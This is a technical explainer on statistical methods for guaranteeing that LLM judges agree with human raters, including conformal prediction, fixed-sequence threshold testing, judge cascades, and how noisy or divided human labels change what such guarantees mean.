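# Guaranteeing that LLM judges agree with human raters who err and disagree

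## What does it mean for an AI judge to agree with people?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the output of another AI system, or picks the better of two outputs, in place of a human rater. Developers use such judges because human rating is slow and expensive. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) imagine a million pairs of outputs to evaluate, far more than people could practically read. A judge can process them all, but the developer still needs to know how often people would have given the same verdicts. Researchers have built statistical methods that guarantee that, among the verdicts the method accepts, the judge matches the human label at least, say, 90% of the time. The value of this guarantee depends on the human label, which may reflect a slip, a shared prejudice or one reasonable opinion among several.

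*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes two common forms of judging task. In single-output grading, the judge reads one output and rates it for a property such as toxicity, often with Yes or No. In pairwise comparison, it reads two outputs and answers Win, Tie or Lose. Some judges give a numeric score instead, and for these the statistical methods produce an interval of plausible scores, as in *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026).

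The record of LLM judges is too mixed to assume that they agree with people. The literature review in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites over 80% agreement with human preferences for strong judges on general chat tasks. It also lists position bias (the verdict changes with the order of the two outputs) and a preference for text the judge itself wrote. Agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. Repeatable scores do not guarantee agreement. In one experiment the review covers, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

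### Confidence, thresholds and the calibration set

Write $f(x)$ for the judge's verdict on an item $x$, and $c(x)$ for its confidence, a number between 0 and 1. The simplest choice for $c(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to its own verdict. In selective evaluation, the system accepts the verdict if $c(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$, and otherwise the judge abstains. The developer can then send the item to a stronger judge or to a person, a step known as escalation. The acceptance rate is the share of items on which the judge does not abstain. (Many papers call this "coverage", a word that has a different meaning below.) The quantity to keep small is the disagreement risk,

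$$R(\lambda) = P\big(f(x) \neq y \,\big|\, c(x) \geq \lambda\big),$$

where $y$ is the reference label, the human label against which the verdict counts as right or wrong.

A judge's confidence is usually inaccurate, so a developer who wants 90% agreement can't just set $\lambda = 0.9$. Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, and found that it matched the human label on about 72% of items. Its confidence differed from its actual agreement rate by about 22 percentage points on average, and the error was overconfidence. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tests taking GPT-4's confidence at face value with a target of 85% agreement. This approach missed the target in every run on two of the four datasets and met it in only a modest share of runs on the other two.

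So the developer needs some human labels. A calibration set is a collection of items, often a few hundred, that people have labelled and on which the developer sets the threshold. For each candidate $\lambda$, one can count how often the accepted verdicts differ from the human labels, and then choose a threshold that keeps the disagreement low with some allowance for luck. (The next section covers how particular methods make that allowance.)

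Extending the result to new items requires an assumption called exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define random variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool. Here each $Z_i$ is an item together with its label, so the new outputs have to resemble the calibration outputs, and the labels people would have given them have to come from the same rating process. A developer who calibrates on the labels of paid crowdworkers and then applies the guarantee to agreement with doctors has broken the assumption, even if the outputs are identical.

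### Split conformal prediction

Many of the guarantees draw on conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach a set of plausible labels to each item. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Suppose that the judge assigns a probability $\hat p(y \mid x)$ to each label, and that the developer tolerates an error rate $\alpha$. Following Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, the procedure goes like this:

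1. Take $n$ calibration items that played no part in building the judge. Give each one the score $s_i = 1 - \hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$, which is large when the judge put little probability on the label that the human gave.
2. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest. With $n = 500$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 451st.
3. For a new item, form the prediction set $C(x) = \{y : 1 - \hat p(y \mid x) \leq \hat q\}$.

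If $\hat q$ is 0.7, for instance, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A judge that splits its probability 80/20 between outputs A and B yields the set {A}, while a 60/40 split yields {A, B}.

The guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the reference label:

$$1-\alpha \;\leq\; P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) \;\leq\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

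(The upper bound also requires that no two scores tie.) The guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks, which Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) give in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Under exchangeability, when the new item's score is ranked among the 500 calibration scores, its rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 501, so it falls among the lowest 451 with probability at least 451/501, just over 0.9. This doesn't depend on how good the judge is, so even a judge that outputs random numbers gets valid sets, though they are too large to be useful.

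The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a developer's own set may give higher or lower coverage. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, true coverage with 1,000 calibration items is typically between 88% and 92%, and it varies more with smaller sets. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) reports that, for factual claims in AI answers, an average guarantee set at $\alpha = 0.10$ met its target on only about 60% of individual data splits.

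The coverage guarantee also averages over items. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Prediction sets that always contain the right label for group A and never for group B have exactly 90% coverage. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers nevertheless sometimes present prediction sets as measures of uncertainty for individual items.

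### Coverage and the error of accepted verdicts

If a selective judge accepts a verdict whenever the prediction set holds a single label, 90% coverage does not guarantee that 90% of the accepted verdicts match the human label. Suppose the method returns both labels on 600 of 1,000 binary items, so those sets always contain the human label. It returns one label on the other 400, and 100 of those labels differ from the human one. Coverage is 900 out of 1,000, as intended, but the disagreement risk among the accepted verdicts is 100 out of 400, or 25%.

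For this reason, Angelopoulos and Bates treat the error rate among accepted predictions as a separate, harder problem. Raising the threshold does not always lower this error rate, so the simple quantile step cannot control it, and they use a different procedure. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that either answer or abstain.

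Readers can also mistake the probability that a system both accepts an answer and gets it wrong, counted over all items, for the disagreement risk. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) bounds this probability for answers to reasoning problems. A system that always abstains meets the bound because it accepts nothing. If a system accepts 20% of items and the bound is 5%, it can still be wrong on a quarter of the items it accepts. It is therefore worth checking whether a published guarantee limits errors as a share of all items or only of accepted ones.

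All of these statements, whatever their denominator, are about labels that somebody recorded. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) presents a guarantee of human agreement but cautions against treating it as a certificate of absolute correctness.

### Three human targets

Suppose 70% of a pool of raters prefer output A and 30% prefer B. These shares are the item's label distribution, written $p(y \mid x)$. A judge can agree with that pool in at least three senses.

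Under the single-rater target, the reference label comes from one rater drawn at random. A judge that picks A agrees with that label 70% of the time, which is the best any judge can do on this item. Under the majority target, the reference label is the one most raters give, so a judge that picks A is right if the majority is that of the whole pool. But a developer rarely has labels from the whole pool, and if only a few raters vote, their majority can differ from the pool's. With three random raters, B wins on this item about 22% of the time. Under the third target, the label distribution, the reference is a soft label that keeps the 70/30 split, and the judge does better the closer its own probabilities are to that split.

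Guerdan and colleagues describe the use of a single winning label as the status quo in validating judges and find that soft labels are seldom used. Published comparisons differ in how they arrive at the single label. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of whether model responses violate a rubric, compares its judge with each annotator separately and finds 86.7% agreement, against 88.9% between pairs of annotators. *Tiny Moves* (2026) includes comparisons with each of two raters and with a strict consensus label, which marks an error as present only if both raters flagged it. If the raters split, the item counts as free of error, so a judge that flags it is counted as wrong even though one of the raters agreed with it.

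How far the targets diverge depends on the material. Few people disagree about whether a picture shows a frog, and *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) found that a single annotator differed from the majority on roughly 5% of images in CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs labeled by about 50 people each. Guerdan and colleagues ran simulations in which raters often had more than one defensible answer. In these, allow-or-suppress decisions based on one rating per item differed from those based on the whole population's ratings on 30% of items.

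### Why labels differ

Some differences are random slips. A rater loses concentration or clicks the wrong button, independently of other raters' slips. For binary labels, the flip rate $\rho$ is the probability that the recorded label is wrong. In *Calibration Is Not Verification*, the judge and the human labels originally disagreed on 37 of 200 factual claims. A second review corrected the human labels on seven of these, which raised agreement to 85%. Because the review covered only disagreements, it could not correct claims on which the judge and the rater had made the same mistake.

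Systematic bias is error that tends to go in one direction. Einbinder and colleagues give the medical example of annotators who are likely to mark abnormal cases as normal when such cases are rare. Adding raters reduces random errors much more than bias, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote, while the majority may share a bias. Both kinds of error are label noise, which means that the recorded label differs from the one it was meant to record.

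When raters disagree because their views differ, rather than because someone made a mistake, there may be no single correct label. Guerdan and colleagues note that toxicity can depend on cultural context, and that raters may reasonably disagree about how helpful a response is because of its length. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports on seven raters who compared 23 pairs of responses. Agreement on individual pairs ranged from 1.00 down to 0.40, which is about the minimum for so few raters and occurs when they split evenly. The researchers chose nearly all of the pairs because AI judges disagreed about them, so the results show that pairs this divisive exist, but not how common they are.

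The question format can make these causes even harder to tell apart. A rater who finds both Yes and No reasonable still has to pick one, and that answer is recorded the same way as a firm opinion. Guerdan and colleagues prove that in this situation the forced answers alone are not enough to determine which options raters found acceptable, even if no rater makes a mistake.

Suppose two raters label the same binary items and agree on 82% of them. This figure is realistic. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which human raters agreed on about 81% of comparisons when ties were excluded and about 63% when they were included.

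One explanation for the 82% agreement is that every item has a correct answer and each rater independently gets it wrong 10% of the time ($\rho = 0.10$). The raters then agree when both are right and when both are wrong. Another is that neither rater makes mistakes, but people disagree about many of the items, and the two raters often give opposite answers on those. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which explanation is correct. In the first case, a good judge could be right more often than either rater. In the second, the disputed items have no correct answer, and the disagreement among people limits how often any judge can match a randomly drawn person.

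More raters per item would help only up to a point. If raters made independent slips 10% of the time, labels would split about nine to one on every item, whereas a mixture of easy and divisive items would produce near-unanimity on some and close votes on others. But labels would also split nine to one throughout if a tenth of raters sincerely held a minority view on each item. Asking the same people again some weeks later would separate slips from views, since people mostly repeat their views but not their slips, although they repeat their biases too. More ratings can't settle whether a steady preference for longer answers is a bias or a legitimate view, because that depends on what the label was supposed to record.

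## How is agreement guaranteed today, and with which human label?

A judge can agree with human labels more often on the calibration set than on new items, because the calibration set is only a sample. Current methods guard against this sampling error, but they take the recorded human labels as given.

In Jung and colleagues' method, the developer picks a tolerated disagreement risk $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The method returns a threshold $\hat\lambda$ and guarantees that $R(\hat\lambda) \leq \alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. If both numbers are 0.1 and many developers each collect their own calibration set, at least nine in ten of them will get a threshold at which the accepted verdicts match the reference label at least 90% of the time.

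### A bound for one threshold

Take a single threshold $\lambda$. Suppose that $n$ calibration items pass it and that the judge disagrees with the reference label on $k$ of them. If the items are independent draws and the true disagreement risk is $R$, then $k$ follows a binomial distribution. Jung and colleagues compute the largest $R$ that is still compatible with so low a count:

$$\hat R^+(\lambda) = \sup\big\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \leq k) \geq \delta\big\}.$$

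The threshold passes if $\hat R^+(\lambda) \leq \alpha$. If the true risk is exactly 10%, 200 accepted items will contain 20 disagreements on average. They will contain 14 or fewer in 9.3% of calibration sets, and 15 or fewer in 14.3%. So at $\delta = 0.1$ a judge can pass with at most 14 disagreements, an observed rate of 7%. Smaller samples require a lower observed rate. Even a judge with no disagreements needs at least 22 accepted items to pass, because a judge with a 10% risk would have no disagreements on 21 items 10.9% of the time.

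### Testing thresholds from high to low

The developer wants the lowest threshold that passes, since it accepts the most items. But testing a hundred thresholds and keeping the lowest that passes makes it more likely that the chosen one passed by chance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of tests, which makes each test very strict. Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing instead. The developer lists the thresholds in advance, tests them from the highest (0.999, say) down, each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. The last threshold that passed becomes $\hat\lambda$.

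A threshold is bad if its true disagreement risk exceeds $\alpha$. The search ends on a bad threshold with probability at most $\delta$, however long the list is. This is because it can only do so if the first bad threshold on the list passes, since a failure there would stop the search, and any given bad threshold passes with probability at most $\delta$.

The list of thresholds must not depend on the human labels, or the argument does not hold. If fewer than 22 calibration items reach the first threshold (with $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$), the search fails immediately and the judge abstains on everything.

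### Simulated Annotators

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leads to a low acceptance rate. Because the judge's own probabilities were badly overconfident, Jung and colleagues built another measure, called Simulated Annotators. They take $N$ human annotators and $K$ example comparisons from each, usually with $N = K = 5$. Given one annotator's choices in its prompt, the judge predicts that annotator's verdict on the new item. The method then averages the predicted probabilities across annotators. The label with the higher average is the verdict, and its average is the confidence. If the simulated annotators disagree, the confidence is low.

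Simulated Annotators reduced the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its actual agreement from about 22 percentage points to 9.5 on AlpacaEval, and from about 20 points to 4 on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries of online posts. Weaker judges gained more. On AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B's raw confidence was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing its right verdicts from its wrong ones, and Simulated Annotators raised it above chance.

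Most of the gain seems to come from averaging over several prompts rather than from simulating annotators. In one ablation, Jung and colleagues kept the example comparisons but replaced the human choices with coin flips. The gap still fell to 11.3 points on AlpacaEval and to about 8 on TL;DR, so roughly 85% of the improvement on AlpacaEval and 75% on TL;DR came without any information about what the annotators preferred. Real choices add some further improvement, and individual annotators' choices add slightly more than majority choices.

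### The cascade and its results

Jung and colleagues then chain three judges, from cheapest to most expensive. Mistral-7B judges every item first, GPT-3.5-turbo judges those on which Mistral-7B abstains, and GPT-4-turbo judges those on which both abstain. They calibrate the first judge on the full calibration set and each later judge only on the items on which all earlier judges abstained. The overall disagreement risk is a weighted average of the three judges' risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. To keep the total failure probability at $\delta$, each judge must pass its test at $\delta/3$. With 200 accepted items, that lowers the number of allowed disagreements from 14 to 12.

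The main experiments used about 500 calibration items, $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. The targets were 90% agreement on TL;DR and 85% on ChatArena, a set of about 5,200 comparisons of chatbot answers.

| Method | TL;DR: acceptance rate | TL;DR: runs that met 90% | ChatArena: acceptance rate | ChatArena: runs that met 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
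| GPT-4-turbo, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set on the observed disagreement rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The cascade is best compared with the third row, where a developer picks the lowest threshold with an acceptable observed rate, without allowing for luck, and misses the target about half the time. The cascade accepts a similar share of items but meets the target in just over 90% of runs, as it should. GPT-4-turbo decided 43.5% of the accepted items on TL;DR but only 17.5% on ChatArena.

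The cascade's cost depends on its settings. With five simulated annotators on ChatArena, it costs about 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once per item, because every judge runs five times. With one simulated annotator, it costs about two thirds as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once per item, and the acceptance rate drops only from 63.2% to 60.9%. For a target of 80%, a cascade without GPT-4-turbo accepted 68.3% of items at about an eighth of the cost.

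All of these judges are old. Better judges can accept more items, so the acceptance rates in the table are weak evidence of what a current model would achieve.

### SCOPE: a looser condition

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, regard this kind of testing as too cautious and propose a condition that lets more verdicts through. They also replace the confidence measure. Their judge compares outputs A and B twice, once in each order, and they average the two probabilities that it assigns to A. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. They convert the average $\bar p$ into an entropy,

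$$s(x) = -\big[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\big],$$

which is largest, at about 0.69, when the judge is evenly split. Here it is 0.67, so the judge would probably abstain. The entropy ranks items in exactly the same order as the averaged probability does, so any benefit comes from asking in both orders. That benefit is real. With Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the chance that a correct verdict ranks above an incorrect one rose from 70% with the raw probability to 78%.

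To choose the threshold, write $S_i = 1$ if the judge accepts calibration item $i$ and $E_i = 1$ if its verdict differs from the reference label. SCOPE takes the most permissive threshold that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i\,(E_i - \alpha) \;\leq\; -1.$$

This works like a running balance. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each accepted agreement adds 0.1, each accepted disagreement subtracts 0.9, and the balance must be at least 1. That minimum keeps the balance from falling below zero if the next item is a disagreement, which would subtract 0.9.

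The experiments drew 2,000 comparisons from each benchmark and split them in half for calibration and testing, 1,000 times. At a target risk of 10%, disagreement among accepted verdicts averaged 9.7% to 9.9% on the three main benchmarks. Acceptance rates on MT-Bench ranged from 24.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 54.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. On JudgeBench, which contains hard reasoning and coding problems, Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate was only 2.3%.

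Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a threshold set on the observed disagreement rate. But that baseline uses the judge's raw probability as its confidence measure. SCOPE's condition is stricter than requiring an observed rate of 10%, so with the same confidence measure it could not accept more verdicts. The gain must come from asking the judge in both orders. Their comparison with Jung and colleagues' method has a similar problem. They based that method's confidence on a vote among five simulated annotators, which allows only three values, whereas the original averages probabilities and can take any value. The reported acceptance rates of 17% to 23% on MT-Bench probably understate how many verdicts the original method would accept.

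### A promise for most calibration sets, or on average

With 200 accepted items and $\alpha = 0.1$, SCOPE requires $k - 20 \leq -1$, which allows up to 19 disagreements, while the binomial test allows up to 14. If the true risk at some threshold were exactly 10%, a sample of 200 would satisfy SCOPE's condition about 47% of the time and the binomial test about 9% of the time.

SCOPE can do this because its guarantee is weaker. It aims to keep the disagreement risk below $\alpha$ only on average over calibration sets, as split conformal prediction does for coverage. In an experiment on MT-Bench with Skywork-Critic, a model fine-tuned to compare responses, the disagreement rate averaged 9.8% against a target of 10%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between splits. If the distribution is roughly symmetric, close to half of the splits exceeded the target. Someone who calibrates once and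 relies on the result for a year would want the guarantee from Jung and colleagues, but an organisation that recalibrates for hundreds of separate tasks may care more about the average.

SCOPE's proof also has a gap. It treats the new item as interchangeable with the calibration items even after the threshold is set, but the threshold was chosen to keep errors low on the calibration items alone. Suppose a judge is wrong on 15% of items at every confidence level. In about 20% of calibration sets, its ten most confident verdicts will all match the human labels ($0.85^{10} \approx 0.197$), and ten agreements are enough to fill the reserve. The judge then accepts some verdicts, and 15% of those are wrong. Because its error rate is the same at every threshold, its disagreement risk averaged over calibration sets is also 15%, which exceeds the 10% bound.

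Fixed-sequence testing would accept the same judge in at most 10% of calibration sets, the failure rate its guarantee allows. SCOPE is more likely to accept it because it checks every threshold and takes the most permissive one that satisfies the condition, even if stricter ones don't. Real judges' confidence is informative, though, and the measured averages on the benchmarks stayed under the target. So SCOPE looks like a good rule of thumb for average performance, but its theorem as stated doesn't hold for every judge.

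Both approaches depend on new items resembling the calibration items. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench, where it does well, and tested it on Chatbot Arena, the disagreement rate was 20.3% against a target of 10%. Jung and colleagues tried a milder change, in which the outputs to be judged came from different AI models than the calibration outputs, and still met their targets in at least 90% of runs. All their data came from ChatArena, however, so the kind of question and the source of the human labels stayed the same.

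### Does the guarantee need higher confidence to mean lower risk?

Two follow-up papers from 2026 claim that the guarantee of Jung and colleagues assumes that the disagreement risk falls as the confidence threshold rises (monotonicity). This claim has some basis in the original paper, where Jung and colleagues write that they can use fixed-sequence testing because the risk is nearly monotonic. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* presents evidence that real judges violate the assumption and tries to correct this.

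But the argument about the first bad threshold makes no use of monotonicity. It works for any list fixed in advance, in any order, even if good and bad thresholds alternate. The proof that *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking* reprints in its own appendix doesn't use monotonicity either. (That proof bounds the risk at one fixed threshold and then applies the bound to the threshold that the data selected. The first-bad-threshold argument is what justifies this step.)

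Without monotonicity, the guarantee still holds, but the judge may accept fewer verdicts. Suppose a judge is very confident about a certain kind of mistake, so that its 30 most confident verdicts include 6 disagreements, while the next 400 include only 20. All 430 verdicts together would easily pass a 10% test, but the search fails on the first 30 and stops, so the judge abstains on everything. A developer who suspects this problem can start the search at a lower threshold, as long as the decision doesn't depend on the calibration labels.

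Seen this way, the new method is a way to accept more items. It runs the judge with many different subsets of the simulated annotators' examples and feeds the resulting probabilities to a small neural network, which outputs a confidence. The network trains on pairs of items, one where the judge agreed with the human label and one where it didn't. It incurs a loss unless the first item's confidence exceeds the second's by a margin $\gamma$. The paper bounds the rate at which the trained network will misorder new pairs:

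$$\text{misordering rate} \;\leq\; \widehat{\mathcal{RK}}_\gamma \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\Phi + \ln(3m/\delta')}{\gamma^2\,(m-1)}}\right).$$

Here $\widehat{\mathcal{RK}}_\gamma$ is the share of training pairs that miss the margin, $m$ is the number of pairs, $\Phi$ grows with the size of the network and its weights, and $\delta'$ is the probability that the bound fails. A wide margin shrinks the second term but makes the first harder to keep small, so the procedure adjusts $\gamma$ during training. The bound assumes independent pairs, but the experiments build 5,000 pairs from about 3,000 examples, so the pairs are not fully independent. Those examples also need their own human labels, about six times as many as the calibration set.

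The network ranks items better. In a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B with a target of 85%, it accepted 38.4% of AlpacaEval items, compared with 34.1% for Simulated Annotators. The share of runs that met the target is harder to interpret. It should be about 90% in every setting, but it ranged from 42.8% to 94.8% across four datasets and two cascades, and it fell short in six of the eight settings. When the judge's raw probability was used as the confidence measure instead, neither cascade met the target in any run on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, although both accepted more than half of the items.

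The paper attributes such results to broken monotonicity. Broken monotonicity can't explain them, because a binomial test on random splits should rarely pass a bad threshold, whatever the order of the items. Noise in the test data could explain a shortfall of a few percentage points, but not failure in every run. The experiments probably depart from the procedure in some way that the paper doesn't identify, such as using thresholds that depend on the labels.

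### Choosing among many candidates

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* makes the same claim about monotonicity for judges that must pick the best of $m$ responses, with $m$ up to 20. As $m$ grows, the judge has to spread its probability over more candidates, and its top probability predicts less reliably whether it is right. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the share of threshold pairs in which the higher threshold had the lower agreement rose from 14% with 5 candidates to 34% with 20.

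The proposed method has two stages. The first uses split conformal prediction with ranks. For each calibration item, the method records where the judge ranked the response people preferred. The conformal quantile of these ranks at $\alpha = 0.1$ becomes $k$, and the shortlist for a new item is the judge's top $k$ candidates. This shortlist contains the response people preferred with probability at least 90%. In the second stage, the judge picks one response from the shortlist if its score is far enough ahead of the runner-up's. A fixed-sequence binomial test sets the required lead so that the error rate $\varepsilon$ is also at most 10%, counting only calibration items whose shortlist contains the response people preferred. Multiplying the two 90% bounds gives the final guarantee of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ agreement.

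This multiplication needs an assumption, because coverage over all items doesn't carry over to the accepted ones. If the judge accepted 40% of items, as Llama-3-8B did on Chatbot Arena, and these included every item whose shortlist missed the human favourite, the misses would make up a quarter of the accepted items. The guaranteed agreement would then drop to $0.75 \times 0.9$, or 67.5%. The paper rules this out by assuming that misses become rarer as the required lead grows, and supports this with measurements. The two-stage guarantee depends on this monotonicity assumption, which the single-stage guarantee that the paper sets out to improve doesn't need. A developer could avoid the assumption by fixing $k$ on separate data and counting all disagreements among accepted items in the second test, including those where the shortlist missed.

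With 10 candidates, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human choice on only 54% to 60% of items when it had to answer all of them. The best two-stage variant accepted 64% to 72% of items and met the 81% target in 95% to 97% of runs. The corresponding single-stage method accepted 50% to 58% of items and met the target in 72% to 79% of runs.

Some of the single-stage figures can't be right. For Llama-3-8B on TL;DR, the paper reports an average agreement of 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but also that 53.8% of runs reached 81%. With that average and spread, fewer than a third of runs could have reached 81%. The two-stage method may well accept more items, but these results are weak evidence that the single-stage guarantee fails.

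### Which human label does each method match?

These proofs don't depend on where the labels come from. Jung and colleagues' theorem holds for any label $y$, and they apply it to two kinds. Where an item has several annotations, they define $y$ as the most common label. TL;DR has several per item, so the 90% target there is for agreement with the majority of a small panel. ChatArena and Auto-J, another set of chatbot comparisons, have one annotation per item, so the 85% on ChatArena is for agreement with a single person's choice.

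One of their TL;DR examples shows how much this matters. An 18-year-old asks about getting a first credit card, and Mistral-7B prefers summary A of the post. The cascade accepts this verdict and it counts as a full agreement, because the majority of the panel also chose A. That majority was 60%. Against one randomly chosen member of the same panel, the verdict would have been wrong 40% of the time. It follows that 85% agreement with single raters can be harder to reach than 90% agreement with majorities, and that a judge can only reach it by accepting mostly items on which people agree. (Jung and colleagues did find higher agreement between people on accepted items than on those where the judge abstained.)

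SCOPE treats the recorded preference as the ground truth and removes all ties. The labels show which calibration items are ties, but nobody knows in advance which new items a person would call a tie, so the judge has to pick A or B for those too. Suppose people would call a fifth of new items ties and the judge accepts these as often as the rest. Every verdict on a tie differs from the human label, so a disagreement risk of 10% on the other items becomes 28% overall. If ties are left out because a wrong verdict on them arguably does little harm, the guarantee covers only agreement with people who have a preference. Auto-J keeps ties as a third label. GPT-4-turbo without abstention matched only 63.2% of Auto-J's human labels, and Jung and colleagues suggest that ties may be the reason.

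*Localize-Then-Decide* assumes that every item has a unique response that humans consider best. A majority always exists with two candidates and an odd number of raters, but with 20 candidates, several may be about equally good, and only a small minority of raters might choose the most popular one. The method still treats only one response as correct, so it counts a judge's choice of a close second as an error.

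| Method | Reference label | What an accepted verdict agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, TL;DR | Most common label among several annotators | The majority of a small panel |
| Jung and colleagues, ChatArena and Auto-J | The only annotation available | One person's choice |
| Badshah and colleagues | Recorded preference, ties removed | The recorded choice, provided that it isn't a tie |
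| *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking* | "Human preference" for one of two outputs | Whatever label each dataset records |
| *Localize-Then-Decide* | A single best response among up to 20 | The recorded favourite, assumed to be unique |

A figure of "90% human agreement" in one of these papers may therefore not be comparable to the same figure in another. None of the methods checks whether the label is right, so wrong labels in the calibration set are used to compute the count $k$ just like correct ones.

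### Numeric scores

The same question comes up when the judge gives a score, say from 1 to 10. Split conformal prediction then sets $\hat q$ to the quantile of the distances $|y - f(x)|$ between human and judge scores on the calibration items. The prediction set becomes the interval $f(x) \pm \hat q$, with the same coverage guarantee as for labels.

The width of the interval depends on whether the reference score is one rater's score or a panel's mean. Suppose that individual raters scatter around the pool's average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the judge's error relative to that average has a standard deviation of half a point. If both are roughly normal, a 90% interval for the mean of five raters extends about 1.1 points on either side of the judge's score. For a single rater, it extends about 1.8 points. The narrower interval would contain a randomly chosen rater's score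 only about 68% of the time.

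## Do errors in the human labels weaken the guarantee?

Label errors don't weaken the guarantee as stated, because it only limits how often accepted verdicts differ from the recorded labels. But they matter to a developer who wants to know how often the verdicts are right. Suppose for now that every item has one correct label and that raters sometimes get it wrong. The true error rate can then be lower or higher than the certified rate, depending on whether the judge makes the same mistakes as the raters.

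### Flips that have nothing to do with the judge

Let $e$ be the share of accepted binary verdicts that are wrong, and suppose that each recorded label is wrong with probability $\rho$, whether or not the judge is right. The verdict and the label differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so the observed disagreement is

$$d = e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = e + \rho(1-2e).$$

With a true judge error of $e = 0.05$ and a label error rate of $\rho = 0.10$, the observed disagreement is 0.14, so the judge appears to miss a 10% target that it comfortably meets. As long as the judge is right more than half the time, independent label flips can only raise the observed disagreement, so a judge that passes has a true error below the certified bound. For example, if 5% of labels are wrong and the observed disagreement is at most 10%, the true error is at most 5.6%.

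Wrong labels lower the acceptance rate. When 10% of labels are wrong, even a perfect judge is expected to disagree with 10% of them, and with 200 accepted items the binomial test would pass it in only 9.3% of calibration sets. Raising the threshold doesn't help if wrong labels are equally common at every level of confidence.

### When the judge repeats the raters' mistakes

Now drop the independence assumption, and let $b$ be the share of accepted items on which the judge and the recorded label are both wrong. With only two possible answers, they must have given the same wrong answer, so these items count as agreements. This gives

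$$d = e + \rho - 2b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e = d - \rho + 2b.$$

Since $b$ lies between 0 and $\rho$, the true error can differ from the observed disagreement by as much as $\rho$ in either direction. Take 1,000 accepted items with 100 disagreements and 80 wrong labels:

| Wrong labels that the judge repeats | Wrong verdicts | True error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2% |
| About 2 (independent mistakes) | About 24 | 2.4% |
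| 40 | 100 | 10% |
| All 80 | 180 | 18% |

So if 8% of the labels are wrong, a judge with a certified disagreement of 10% could have a true error of 18%. But the true error exceeds the observed disagreement only if the judge repeats more than half of the wrong labels.

Shared difficulty isn't enough to cause this. Suppose that the judge's error rate $e(x)$ and the flip rate $\rho(x)$ vary with the kind of item, but that within each kind the two err independently. Averaging over items gives

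$$d = e + \rho(1-2e) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(e(x), \rho(x)\big),$$

which is the binary case of a lemma in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024). If the same items are hard for both, the covariance is positive and the disagreement is lower than the independent formula predicts. Say the judge and the rater both guess on 200 of 1,000 accepted items and make no mistakes on the rest. Each is wrong on about 100 items, and they disagree on about 100, so the true error and the observed disagreement are both 10%. The disagreement can't drop below the true error in this way unless there is some kind of item on which the judge is wrong more than half the time.

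A shared bias can produce such items. Suppose that on 100 of the 1,000 items the longer answer is worse, and that raters choose it 80% of the time and the judge 90% of the time. The judge is wrong on 90 items but disagrees with the raters on only about 26, so the observed disagreement is 2.6% when the true error is 9%. The literature review in *JABER* (2026) lists response length and presentation order among the influences that consistently affect LLM judges. How far people share these biases varies between rater pools.

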